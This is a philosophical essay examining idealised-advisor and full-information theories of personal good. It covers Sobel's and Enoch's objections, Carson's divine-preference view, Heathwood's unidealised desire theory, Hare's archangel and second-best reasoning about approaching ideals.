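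A rock wants nothing, so it has nothing to idealise, and one godlike being is no more its ideal self than any other. An ant may have drives to follow a scent or carry food, but many very different minds could develop from those drives. Neither example proves much about humans, who start with far more to idealise.

The dog is a better comparison, since it has attachments, fears and favourite places. If the preferences of a person's informed self settle her good because they are improved versions of her own, the same should apply to the dog. Someone who accepts this for people but not for dogs has to identify a relevant difference. The best candidate is that people wonder what they would want if they knew more, and often want to act on the answer, while dogs presumably don't. This difference is real, but it gives the evaluator authority over A only because A cares about being better informed,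 so it can't support an evaluator whose verdict means nothing to her.

Railton's formulation also gives quite a sensible answer for the dog. An informed advisor considering what to want in the dog's condition would probably want relief from pain, a warm bed and familiar people nearby. So the comparison doesn't show that idealised advice about dogs is absurd. But a good vet who had never been a dog would give the same advice. The advice is good because the advisor understands the dog's pains and pleasures, not because it used to be the dog. If this is also true of people, the evaluator's knowledge of A matters, but its preferences don't make anything good for her.

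### What the limits contribute

Sobel's deeper objection to removing human limits is that they "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy, who quotes this claim, compares it to a complaint about Rawls's political theory, in which imaginary people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Critics objected that these people were too abstract, because real decisions depend on the particular ties the theory removed.

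Some examples suggest what Sobel may have in mind. A person has a limited number of evenings, so spending one with a friend in hospital means giving something up, and the friend knows it. A being that can be everywhere at once gives up nothing by visiting. Adults tire of noughts and crosses because they can see how every game will go. A powerful enough mind would see chess the same way, and might find it odd that A spends every Thursday at a chess club. Courage, suspense and relief also depend on not knowing how things will turn out.

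Railton's formulation lets a defender answer part of this objection. Adults who are bored by noughts and crosses still play it with children, and can see that the children are having fun. An evaluator that gets nothing from chess might likewise recommend Thursdays at the chess club to someone who enjoys them.

But Sobel's claim goes further than a loss of interest in chess, because it concerns the capacity to value. If scarcity and uncertainty help make people capable of caring about anything in the way they do, an evaluator without them may have no human preferences left to base its advice on. It might know that A loves the club, as a biologist knows that moths fly towards light, but have no attitude of its own that could make this matter. In that case, A's good would have no source on the constitutive reading.

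The defender's answer depends on whether limits only form people's values or are also needed to sustain those values. A woman who learned thrift in poverty may stay thrifty after she becomes rich. If all human values are like this, an evaluator that develops from A can lose her limits but keep what they taught her. If some values are more like the suspense of a game, which vanishes once the player knows the result, the evaluator will lose them along with the limits. Sobel's claim, as Murphy quotes it, doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so it doesn't show that an unlimited mind couldn't value human things, but the defender can't assume that it could.

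Giving the evaluator temporary limits, as in the amnesia model, only partly solves the problem, because the evaluator would still have to judge A's life after those limits were gone. A theorist could instead make some limits permanent. This would protect the values that depend on them, but the theorist would have to accept an evaluator that can't do everything the critics demand.

### A kind God instead of a better self

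A theorist could also give up the idea that the evaluator is a version of the person. Quinn (2002) describes a theory of this kind in his review of Thomas Carson's *Value and the Good Life*. Carson rejects full-information theories of human rationality because of human limitations. He argues that if a suitable God exists, God's preferences are the standard for correct human preferences, so a person is right to prefer something if and only if God prefers that she prefer it.

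This avoids several difficulties. An omniscient God already has full information, so no human has to become omniscient, and nobody has to explain how a being without A's limits could still be A. God's preferences get their authority from God's attitude to human beings.

An omniscient but malicious God would be no guide to what is good for humans, so Carson first required God to be loving. He then decided that any plausible idea of love probably assumes that some things are already good or bad. His theory was supposed to explain value without assuming it, so he replaced love with traits he could describe in psychological terms. Carson's God cares deeply about human beings for their own sake, is pleased by their pleasure and distressed by their suffering, and is inclined to remove that suffering. This God would ordain suffering only for its effect on the people who suffer.

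These descriptions avoid the word "good", but they don't explain why the standard should be a kind God rather than a cruel one, whom Carson could describe just as neutrally. The natural answer, that suffering is bad for people, assumes part of what the theory is meant to explain. Shemmer found the same problem with a benevolent advisor. Carson could answer that kindness matters because people care about their own suffering. That seems reasonable, but it again ties what is good for people to what they care about.

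Quinn's main objection is that God's preferences can support opposite answers about whether something is good. In an example of Carson's, God prefers that Richard Nixon leave office in 1974, but also prefers that Nixon's wife and daughters want him to stay. Quinn asks whether Nixon's departure is then good, because God prefers it, or bad, because his family rightly prefer the opposite, and the theory doesn't settle this.

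Quinn argues that God's direct preference need not override a human's, because Carson allows God to have desires that God would prefer not to have. In the story of Abraham and Isaac, God commands Abraham to kill his son and later sends an angel to stop him. Suppose God prefers throughout that Isaac live, but for a time also prefers that Abraham prefer to kill him. If God approves of the second preference but not the first, the first is incorrect by Carson's standard, and it is hard to see why it should override Abraham's preference, which is correct. Quinn adds that such conflicts might be common, since God might want people to have whatever preferences they form through honest inquiry, while often directly preferring something else.

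To resolve these conflicts, we would need to know a lot about God's psychology. Quinn notes that Carson criticised some moral realists for relying on a theory of human psychology that nobody has yet worked out. Quinn thinks a theory of divine psychology would be even more speculative.

Carson holds that if no suitable God exists, a preference is correct if all possible ideal observers would want the person to have it. Where they would disagree, he relies on what she would prefer from a perspective she could actually reach, which need not be fully informed, provided no better perspective open to her would reverse the preference. So without such a God, superhuman evaluators have authority only where they all agree. Carson's appeal to a caring God also suggests that an evaluator's authority could come from caring about A rather than from being A. People often accept advice from parents, old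 friends and good doctors on this basis. It fits the tracking reading best, because a friend who wants A's pain to stop usually wants this because the pain is bad for her, and it would still be bad for her if the friend stopped caring.

### How far the evaluator can go and still be A

The cost of adding power depends on which objection the theorist is trying to answer.

| Objection | What would answer it | Is the evaluator still recognisably A? |
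|---|---|---|
| She has false beliefs or lacks simple facts | The relevant facts | Yes, since people learn such things every day |
| She forgets, or reasons badly | Better memory and more time | Usually, though she may change if grief never fades |
| Panic or temptation distorts her choice | Calm | Yes, unless she becomes so calm that little matters to her |
| She can't learn about all her possible lives | Experience of an enormous number of lives | Doubtful |
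| She can't appreciate lives that would give her a different character | The feelings of people she has never been | Only if her own concerns survive alongside theirs |
| Each evaluator has limits that a later one would overcome | Powers that grow without end | Only if her concerns change less and less |

The last row depends on how quickly the evaluators change. Suppose each one loses 1% of the concerns it inherits. The hundredth successor has 37% of A's original concerns, but the five-hundredth has less than 1%. Now suppose the first successor loses 10%, the second 5% of what remains, the third 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every evaluator then keeps more than 81% of A's concerns, however long the series. So evaluators could grow in power without limit and still share most of A's concerns. But a defender would need a reason to expect the second pattern, and the idea of greater power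 doesn't provide one.

A percentage is also a crude measure of resemblance. An evaluator that keeps 81% of A's concerns but loses her love for her children may be less like her than one that keeps only half of them, including that love. Noggle distinguishes the central concerns that make up a person's identity from peripheral ones. A defender could use this distinction to require every evaluator to keep A's central concerns, but this only helps if those concerns are clear enough to identify in advance. The requirement would also protect a central concern that A would be better off without, such as a lifelong wish for revenge.

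To see the trade-off, let R be the number of the last evaluator that is still recognisably A. If the verdict on two lives settles before R, human weakness is no objection to it, and A has some reason to accept it as her own. In the earlier example, the adventurous life overtakes the quiet one at E₆. If R is 50, A can regard that verdict as what she would want if she knew more, and the evaluators from E₆ to E₅₀ all support it. But if the adventurous life took the lead only at E₅₀₀, every evaluator that A could recognise as herself would prefer the quiet life for her. Under the definition, the adventurous life would still be better for her, because minds that no longer share her concerns prefer it.

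## Why idealise at all, and why go as far as the limit?

The more an evaluator differs from A, the stronger the reason a defender needs for the changes. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why a theorist who thinks that attitudes make things good should improve anyone's attitudes at all. He argued that the obvious reason is available only to someone who rejects that theory.

### The watch

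People often have good reason to improve their ways of finding things out. A woman who uses her watch to tell the time can make it more reliable by charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on her watch, so the watch can be wrong, and a flat battery makes that more likely.

Now suppose that the watch's reading determined the time. If the watch stopped at noon, it would stay noon. Charging the battery couldn't make the watch more accurate because, as Enoch puts it in a passage Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

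On the constitutive reading, attitudes resemble this second watch. If A's desires make things good for her, they can't be mistaken about what is good, so a theorist can't justify replacing them with E₁₀₀₀'s as more accurate. A defender could answer that only the improved desires make things good, so A's own can be wrong. That is consistent, but it is like saying that one particular watch, cleaned and charged, determines the time, and Enoch asks why it should be that watch.

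### Four possible reasons

Greater accuracy is the first reason Enoch considers, and it fits only the tracking reading.

The second reason to idealise is that idealised theories give better answers. A theory that counts every actual desire seems to imply that drinking the bleach is good, while a full-information theory doesn't. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised theories are right in every case. But many theories could match all our judgements, and a good theory needs more than that. He suspects that nobody would have idealised if actual desires had given the right answers. If he is right, the idealisation is ad hoc, because its only purpose is to remove counterexamples.

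Sobel doubts that this explains why so many philosophers were drawn to full information. Someone who wanted to rig a theory to produce answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose an evaluator whose verdicts are so hard to discover. That is a fair point about motives, but the same difficulty also makes the theory's mistakes hard to detect.

David Lewis had suggested a third reason, based on how people ordinarily justify claims about value. When they aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the resulting judgment more. In Ben-Moshe's example, someone who praises lifelong solitude loses credibility if he turns out to have little idea what such a life involves. Enoch accepts that people reason this way, but he thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value to get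 right. Their practice therefore supports the first picture of the watch.

The last reason is revisionary. A theorist can admit that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, declare the assumption false, and offer a replacement that keeps as much of the practice as possible. Similarly, people kept the word "sunrise" after learning that it is the earth that moves. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't apply to a theory of this kind. He concludes just that only a revisionary theory is likely to justify its idealisation without being ad hoc. As Sobel observes, this weakens Enoch's challenge considerably, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in that spirit.

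The concession helps the asymptotic reading less, because a revisionist still has to say which habits to keep and how far to extend them. People choosing between two cities trust a friend who has lived in both over one who has only seen photographs, but they have no habit of deferring to a mind that has lived a trillion lives. A revised version of their practice needn't include such deference.

### Wanting the thing itself

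Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason to idealise, which is that information gives a person a more accurate view of what an option would be like. The improved evaluator has independent facts to get right, but they are facts about the option and not about its value.

His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. Each precaution gives her a better idea of what the flavours are like to eat. The testers can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour ought to win, and can even run the test double-blind. So we can have a good reason to improve a procedure without already having a right answer for it to reach.

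Sobel then explains why desires formed in this way should have authority. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She does want to marry him in the ordinary sense, but she is attracted to a marriage she imagines, which isn't available. In Sobel's sense, her desire is genuinely for the real marriage only if it would survive an accurate view of that marriage. A theorist who bases a person's good on her desires has an obvious reason to prefer desires that are genuinely for their objects.

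Enoch claimed that actual desires are the natural choice for such a theorist, because the point of the theory was that a person's good shouldn't be alien to her. Sobel replies that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has no reason to feel that it is being forced on him, and travellers happily ask local people where to eat. But people do feel alienated from some of their actual desires, such as a craving they wish they didn't have. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the challenge stands.

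Sobel's reply is most convincing about tastes. One could object that the ice-cream taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and that the test only tells her how to get it. Sobel points out that Enoch can't make this objection, because Enoch thinks that letting information correct only a person's choice of means also needs a justification, but other critics could. When A compares the village with surgery, there may be nothing she wanted all along that both lives provide in different amounts. Information then changes what she wants for its own sake, and the ice-cream test does less to show that the change has authority. Even so, Sobel has answered the charge that theorists can have no reason to idealise unless they already believe in independent value.

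### How far each reason goes

Different reasons for idealising justify giving the evaluator different amounts of power. Dorsey, who also thinks that theories of this kind must idealise, argues that both critics and defenders have missed how different the roles of idealisation can be.

On the tracking reading, more power is better whenever it makes an evaluator more accurate. This reading also explains why good evaluators should converge, because they all track the same thing, just as good watches all measure the same time. If two series of evaluators settled on different verdicts, at least one would be faulty. But nothing special happens at the limit. A watch that is right to the minute is good enough for catching a train, and E₁₀ may be good enough for most of A's choices. More power also doesn't guarantee accuracy, just as a bigger battery won't correct a watch that runs ten minutes fast.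 And on this reading, an evaluator's preferences don't make anything good, however accurate they are.

Sobel's reason fits the constitutive reading, but it may stop supporting further idealisation early in the series. Suppose E₄₀ is the first evaluator to see accurately what both the village and surgery would be like for A. Later evaluators may know how many fish are in the harbour, but that doesn't make their desires any more genuinely for life in the village. If they agree with E₄₀, continuing the series changes nothing. If they disagree while seeing the two lives no more accurately, something other than understanding has changed them, such as growing indifference, and Sobel's reason doesn't support following them. He notes that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and Lewis only accurate powers of imagination, rather than knowledge of every truth.

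Extra experience can even make the view less accurate, as it does for an evaluator who remembers the city while living in the village. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which nobody can have twice. He accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it can't supply an accurate forecast. An early evaluator may be better placed to judge such experiences than any of its successors, but its verdict wouldn't count under the asymptotic definition, which depends only on what happens from some point on.

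A defender can reply that seeing a whole life accurately might take far more than human powers, and that E₄₀ could already be far beyond us. Sobel's argument doesn't rule this out. It gives the defender a reason to idealise as far as understanding requires, but no reason to go further.

Sobel mentions another reason, which seems to support idealising all the way to complete information. A theorist could say, in the spirit of Hume, that reason's job is to discover truths and that desires are neither true nor false. Desires formed with complete information would then be as influenced by reason as they could be, and each further truth would make the evaluator more rational. Sobel sets this reason aside because it doesn't seem to be what the theory's defenders had in mind. It also treats knowing more as being more rational, but someone who memorises a railway timetable from 1950 knows more without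 her desires becoming more reasonable.

Norlin compares these theories to the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. That account idealises too, since it ignores how a lemon looks in the dark. But the conditions are ordinary, and stronger eyesight doesn't bring a viewer ever closer to the true colour. A drop of blood looks red in daylight and its separate cells look pale yellow under a microscope, but nobody concludes that blood is really pale yellow. If being good for A also depends on a response, the right conditions may be good human ones. A defender can answer that people defer to the better informed about how to live but not to microscopes about colour, although they defer to the better informed only up to a point.

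### Counting only actual desires

A theorist can avoid the problem by not idealising. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the view that only the satisfaction of a person's actual desires contributes to her well-being. His theory does not exclude desires just because she would lose them under better conditions. Murphy observes that if desire theories needed an informed evaluator, Sobel's and Rosati's arguments, if successful, would refute them.

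He also sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Suppose a man takes up Italian because he wrongly thinks his grandmother came from Naples, and grows to love the language for its own sake. His mistake doesn't seem to make speaking it well any less good for him.

The obvious difficulty is that people want things that harm them. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) answers this with a theory that adds up satisfactions and frustrations over a whole life, counting only what a person wants for its own sake. Getting such a thing is good for her, and failing to get it is bad for her, in proportion to how strongly she wants it.

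In one of Heathwood's cases, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that pollution has made it unsafe. Suppose quenching his thirst is worth 5 points to him, staying thirsty is worth −5, and the illness would frustrate other desires worth 40. His total is 5 − 40 = −35 if he drinks and −5 if he doesn't, so he is better off staying thirsty. On the theory, the drink is still good in itself, as with the cherry pie. That seems right, because he would be better off drinking if he were going to die within the hour anyway.

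Desire theories need a further condition to handle disappointment. Sidgwick compared some long-desired things to "Dead Sea apples", which turn to dust and ashes when eaten. Heathwood requires that a person still want the thing while she has it, so a gadget she orders after a night of television adverts does her no good if she has stopped wanting it by the time it arrives. If she is delighted with it and can afford it, Heathwood thinks she is better off, even if the adverts made her want it.

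This theory avoids almost every objection from human limits, because it has no evaluator. No mind has to live a trillion lives, remember them, stay sane or resemble A. It still needs facts about which desires A would have in each life, and a common scale for their strength, as Bykvist's method did. It even covers the man who has never tasted pineapple, provided he would want more after the first bite, because that desire belongs to the life in which he tries it.

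The harder cases involve people who have learned to want too little. Suppose a society bars a woman from school and paid work, and she comes to want only a tidy house, which she has. A standard argument for idealising is that we should look past such adapted desires. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that replacing these desires is a mistake, and that a theory without idealisation can explain why her well-being shouldn't be limited to fulfilling them. We could use Heathwood's sum to do this. If her satisfied desires add up to 20 points, but she would have wanted and achieved enough to reach 50 if she had been free, the restrictions have harmed her, however contented she is.

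But the theory approves of the restrictions if they make her want the house intensely enough to reach 60. The same goes for thorough brainwashing. Heathwood thinks a desire can be inauthentic only in the sense that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and someone who has been completely brainwashed may have no others left. A full-information theory at least lets an informed version of her object, although that version may not do so, as the example of the book that turns its readers into egoists showed.

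Heathwood accepts similar results elsewhere. On his view, a man who loves the piped music in a dentist's waiting room is as well off as his twin who enjoys a Mozart concerto equally. A life spent counting blades of grass can be high in welfare but low in achievement or dignity, and Heathwood thinks we confuse these scales when we call it a bad life for the person living it. This explains many reactions well, but it is less satisfying in the case of the brainwashed woman, because we are troubled by what has happened to her, not by how much she has achieved.

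Some problems for the theory are not reasons to idealise. Heathwood thinks his simple version is probably false because of desires about remote matters. In Derek Parfit's example, someone meets a sick stranger on a train, hopes he will recover, and never hears of him again. It is odd to say that the stranger's recovery benefits the person who hoped for it. Full information wouldn't solve this problem, since a fully informed person could hope for the recovery just as strongly.

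Part of Enoch's challenge also remains, because he argues that any theory that counts only some actual desires has to justify the selection. Heathwood's restriction has a fairly simple justification. If someone wants to switch on a CD player only to hear a song, she is after hearing the song, and switching on the player adds nothing.

### As much as a person could know

Norlin offers a compromise in which full information means everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This keeps some idealisation but doesn't require a superhuman mind. The advisor doesn't have to survey a trillion lives or acquire feelings that the person could never have, and is more likely to want things she can care about.

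The phrase "everything she is capable of knowing" is unclear, because a woman may be able to read any book in a library but not all of them. If twenty facts bear on her choice and she can keep any ten, but no more, in mind at once, there are 184,756 sets of ten, and each gives her an equally well-informed advisor. Those advisors may disagree because her memory is limited, and more memory would remove this kind of disagreement.

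The proposal also deals poorly with mistakes that people can't correct for themselves. A toddler who knew everything she could understand about an injection might still want to avoid it, because she can't understand disease. The proposal would then imply that the injection isn't good for her, which is plainly wrong. Heathwood's theory avoids this result, since illness would frustrate many of her desires. An adult with severe dementia presents the same problem. Norlin proposes the definition only loosely, and a better one might refer to what a competent adult could know, but then the standard would no longer depend on the particular person's abilities.

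### An informed bystander

Ben-Moshe limits the evaluator differently, by removing only the faults that people already complain about in one another. Since his theory concerns moral judgement, his evaluator is an observer and not A's advisor. His reply to Enoch builds on how people come to imagine Adam Smith's spectator. They habitually look past ill-informed or self-interested judges, which gives them a reason for a modest idealisation. Since patterns of approval make up our first assessments of conduct, he thinks it reasonable to hold that the spectator's approval makes conduct right.

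That habit is a good reason to consult an impartial spectator, but the claim that the spectator's approval makes conduct right has weaker support. We first judge distance by how far away things look, but distance doesn't consist in how things look to anyone. Ben-Moshe says he isn't trying to rule out independent moral facts conclusively, and that his argument is partly for people who already doubt them.

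In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen offers a reason to give the spectator this authority that doesn't depend on how we form assessments. He argues that acting on uncorrected attitudes causes practical problems, which people solve by agreeing to discount some reactions and rely on others. Two neighbours who each judge a boundary dispute from their own point of view will never settle it, so they have a reason to treat an impartial view as authoritative, whether or not they think it detects anything. He adds that different problems call for different ideal judges, such as an impartial spectator for morality and an ideal critic for art.

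On this account, idealisation should stop when the problem is solved. For example, a sensible bystander who has heard both neighbours can settle where a fence should go, and a vastly more powerful mind could add little. This answers Enoch's question of why we should idealise at all, but it gives no reason to approach the limit.

The modest observer avoids the objections about madness, alien concerns and impossible powers of appreciation. Ben-Moshe's example of moral progress shows how much people can achieve with ordinary knowledge and no superhuman powers. John Newton, an eighteenth-century captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist, wrote that he had often slept safely in African towns, in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door. He used experiences like this to contradict people who called Africans savages, and he tried to make his readers see the voyage as the captives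 did.

The theory has more difficulty when a harm is hard to trace. A well-meaning bystander may approve of a tax that ruins people two countries away, because nobody could have traced all its effects. Ben-Moshe concedes that the facts relevant to a complicated political decision may exceed ordinary human capacities, and replies that utilitarianism has the same problem. But a utilitarian can say that the tax is wrong even if no human could find out. The modest theory implies this only if its spectator knows more than any human could, which makes the theory less modest.

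### Informed preferences

Fumagalli's defence of informed rather than ideal preferences stays closest to A's personal good. Fumagalli takes Loeb, Rosati and Sobel to be objecting specifically to ideal preferences. Informed preferences require no superhuman memory or experience.

Another objection is that we have no reason to think each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them whose preferences economists could uncover. Fumagalli answers with a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel that assumes no such agent. One option counts as clearly better for someone if she never chooses the other when the first is available. For example, if A picks the same pension plan however the form lists the plans, that plan counts as better for her. If she always picks whichever plan comes first, the method doesn't rank the plans unless she misread the form. Like the requirement that every series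 of evaluators agree, the method gains reliability by leaving some options unranked.

Fumagalli justifies asking for information and consistency partly by saying that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher welfare-relevant payoffs. This comes close to the answer about the watch, since it seems to measure the preferences against a good that they are supposed to constitute. His examples suggest a better interpretation, in which the preferences are measured against something else the person wants. Misinformed people often fail to reach their own goals. And someone who prefers the village to the parish, the parish to surgery and surgery to the village might pay £1 for each swap and end up back where she started, £3 poorer.

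The theory handles misread labels and rash purchases better than harms that nobody can yet detect. If a well contains a poison unknown to science, A's preference for drinking from it may be as informed as anyone's could be. Fumagalli could reply that drinking will frustrate A's informed preference for staying healthy, and that this outweighs satisfying her preference for the drink. But then adding up her preferences over a life, as Heathwood does, gives the right answer without requiring that they be informed.

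Fumagalli lets the amount of information required vary with the person and the choice, and doesn't think this is a problem. But the variation needs a principle, since a theorist who could set the standard freely could set it to get the desired answer. Sobel's reason provides the principle that a person needs enough information to see what her options would really be like. A menu may be enough for choosing lunch, but choosing between the village and surgery may require more information than any human could take in. In that case, a moderate theorist who accepts the principle must either say that neither life is better for A or allow an evaluator with more than human powers.

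## Can bounded people find out what an unbounded evaluator would prefer?

If choosing well between the village and surgery takes more information than any human could absorb, A has to choose without it. A superhuman evaluator's verdict may still make one life better for her, but she cannot consult it. Critics conclude that such a standard is useless to people. Defenders answer that people can often predict the verdict, or can follow rules that lead them to the same choice without thinking about the evaluator.

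### A verdict out of reach

Kawall, who defends ideal observer theories, quotes two versions of the complaint that people can't reliably tell how an ideal observer would respond. Linda Zagzebski thinks we can guess its response only as far as we can imagine its standpoint. People can become more impartial by trying, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how one would then feel. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord describes a worry he finds in Hume, not one of his own. Nobody can trace all the effects of a person's character, so people will guess differently about the observer's opinion of that person, and appealing to the observer gives them no common standard for settling the disagreement.

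On Sayre-McCord's interpretation, Hume preferred a "general point of view", from which we judge a person by the usual effects of such a character on the people close to him. Kawall doubts that this point of view is much easier to reach. A judge would need to know the person's real motives, which a good liar hides, and a politician may affect a whole nation. Two judges who disagree about the politician could also disagree about which of them has taken the right point of view.

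Kawall's main reply is that we can predict a mind's reactions without sharing its perspective. A zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate, and she doesn't need certainty, only a method that is usually right. Critics worry that an omniscient observer might care about facts we would never think of, such as judging a white lie by the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall sees no reason to expect this, because the best-informed good people we know ignore such facts. His example is Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty, and there is no sign that she took distant comets into account.

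The comparison with bats is weaker than it looks, because a zoologist can check her predictions by watching bats. With the ideal observer, we can only see how people's judgements change as they learn more and assume that the pattern continues. In the earlier example, the adventurous life overtook the quiet one at E₆. If humans range from E₁ to E₄, even the wisest of them prefer the quiet life, and a survey of Kawall's exemplars would give the wrong answer. From E₁ to E₄, the adventurous life scores −2, 3, 4.67 and 5.5, so we might expect it to pass the quiet life's 6 soon, but scores that rise like this could also level off at 5.9.

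Kawall's argument works best when the facts people already know point overwhelmingly one way, as they do about torture. He distinguishes right acts from justified ones to handle cases where a crucial fact is hidden. A lunatic who puts fluoride in a village's water, hoping to poison everyone, may do the right thing by strengthening the villagers' teeth, but he deserves no praise. A careful doctor who prescribes a drug with an undetectable defect does the wrong thing but isn't to blame. This distinction answers the complaint that holding people to an inaccessible standard would be unfair. But it gives a person little help in choosing, because she still has to weigh her evidence in the ordinary way to find out which choice is justified.

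### Archangels and ordinary people

Kawall denies an assumption behind much of the complaint, that people are supposed to decide by imagining the evaluator. A theorist can offer a criterion for what makes something good or right without offering a method for making choices. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child doesn't stop to consider ideal observers, and they might approve of him all the more for that.

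The philosopher R. M. Hare built a moral theory around a similar distinction. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, the archangel instantly surveys every option and its consequences, and chooses one it could accept no matter whose place it had to occupy. Hare contrasts it with the "prole", named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, who can't reason this way at all and relies on principles learned from others. Real people resemble both to some extent.

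Hare holds that the right act is whatever the archangel would pronounce right, but that people usually do better if they don't try to think like the archangel. They have little time, and they easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie will do no harm. They also need principles simple enough to learn and to apply to new cases. A driver who worked out from scratch at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake would be terrible at driving. Hare therefore recommends that people accept the principles that bring their actions closest to the archangel's, and he wants them to feel bad about breaking them.

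Imitating the archangel's reasoning can lead a person away from its verdicts. Suppose A makes a hundred promises, and the archangel would have her keep 95 of them. If she always keeps her promises, she agrees with the archangel 95 times. If she considers each case on its merits, she may spot all five exceptions but also wrongly talk herself out of keeping 15 other promises, so that she agrees with it only 85 times.

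Bernard Williams objected that people can't comfortably combine the two ways of thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, someone with a deep aversion to killing sees a proposed killing as terrible in itself, but from the archangel's viewpoint her aversion is merely a useful device for producing good results. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, general principles and the aim of victory all at once. According to the entry, this reply is convincing for rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop working, but not for principles that people are supposed to feel bad about breaking. That seems right, but the difficulty of living with Hare's theory doesn't show that the archangel's verdicts are wrong.

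A further problem is how to choose the principles. Hare's example is a rule about seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one, even though we can easily imagine a driver trapped by a belt in a burning car. We can calculate this because hospitals can count injuries without knowing what an archangel would prefer. Nobody has similar data on how often people who stayed in their villages lived the lives their archangels would have chosen for them.

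### When getting closer makes things worse

Perhaps A should become as much like the evaluator as she can, by learning more and reasoning better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a common way of applying ideal standards to real people. No human can check all her beliefs for consistency, but a thoughtful adult checks more of them than a child does, and seems more rational for it.

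In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition of an ideal fails, meeting more of the others can make the result worse. For example, a factory that poisons a river is also the only seller of paint, so it charges high prices and makes less paint than it would if it had competitors. Ending the monopoly would satisfy one condition of an ideal market, but the factories would then make more paint and release more poison.

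The same thing can happen to A. An evaluator with all the facts might score surgery at 7 for her and the village at 6. A has two false beliefs. She overestimates surgeons' pay, which adds 3 points to her score for surgery, and she overestimates their hours, which takes off 3.

| A's score for surgery | Wrong about the hours | Right about the hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong about the pay** | 7 | 10 |
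| **Right about the pay** | 4 | 7 |

With both mistakes, A correctly prefers surgery. If a friend corrects only her belief about pay, her score falls to 4 and she chooses the village, which is the worse choice, even though she now has one false belief instead of two. A perfectly rational person can expect free information to improve her choices on average, because she takes into account that what she learns may be one-sided. A has no such guarantee, and even a perfectly rational person may be unlucky in a particular case.

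Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the second-best theorem extends well beyond economics, including to the choice of abstract moral and political principles. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* applies it to problems about knowledge, such as how a research community should divide its work. The theorem shows that moving closer to an ideal can do harm, but not that it usually does. Most people who find out what surgeons earn, for example, probably choose better as a result.

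Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the trouble may lie in how we measure closeness to the ideal. In an example of Amartya Sen's, someone prefers red wine to white but would rather drink white than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. Schwarz thinks that if we describe the options only by features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, the best achievable option may be the closest to the ideal. Measured by how much the drinker enjoys it, the white wine is closer to the red than the mixture. This is a good defence of approximation as a goal, but it is less useful to A as a guide, because she would have to know which features of a life are valuable, and how valuable they are, before she could measure the distance.

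People also have to allow for faults that an ideal agent wouldn't have. *Second best epistemology* (DiPaolo 2019) distinguishes "norms of perfection", which describe how a perfect agent would behave, from "norms of compensation", which describe how an imperfect agent should make up for her faults. For example, a perfect driver never needs to pull over for a nap because she never gets drowsy, but a drowsy driver who copied her by driving on would be making a serious mistake.

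### An ideal with the same evidence

There may not even be an ideal version of A to compare her with. In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust considers the idea that a person is more rational the closer her degrees of confidence are to an ideally rational counterpart's. The comparison is fair only if both have the same evidence. If you know that a tossed coin is fair but haven't seen it land, you should be 50% confident that it came up heads. A counterpart who has seen it land on tails would be much less confident of heads, but that doesn't make you irrational.

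Daoust then describes a participant in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The experimenters describe Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Like about 80% of the original participants, this person chooses the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. After reading the study, the participant realises that she reasons badly about probability and sensibly starts asking other people for help with such problems.

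To measure how close this response is to ideal, we would need a perfectly rational counterpart who knew what the person knows. But she knows she has broken a rule of ideal rationality, and her counterpart can't know this about itself because it has never broken one. An ideal agent might doubt its own rationality if it had misleading evidence, but it couldn't know something false. So the person has no ideal counterpart with the same evidence. Daoust concludes that approximation can't justify ideals in every case, though it may in many.

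Railton's advisor avoids this problem because it doesn't have to share A's evidence. It knows about A's weakness as a fact about her, and can want her to consult a statistician. But A then has to predict the advice of someone who knows far more than she does, and she may have no idea what it would be. The alternative, an ideal that shares all her evidence, may be impossible.

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr defends studying what perfectly rational believers with unlimited computing power would believe. She argues that ideals can matter even to people who can't reach them, and compares the norms of rationality to the rules of a library. A borrower ought to return her books by six o'clock, but if it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements don't conflict, because they are based on the same ranking of possibilities and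 differ only in which facts are held fixed. Similarly, a person ought never to forget evidence, but if she has forgotten some, she ought to believe what fits the evidence she remembers.

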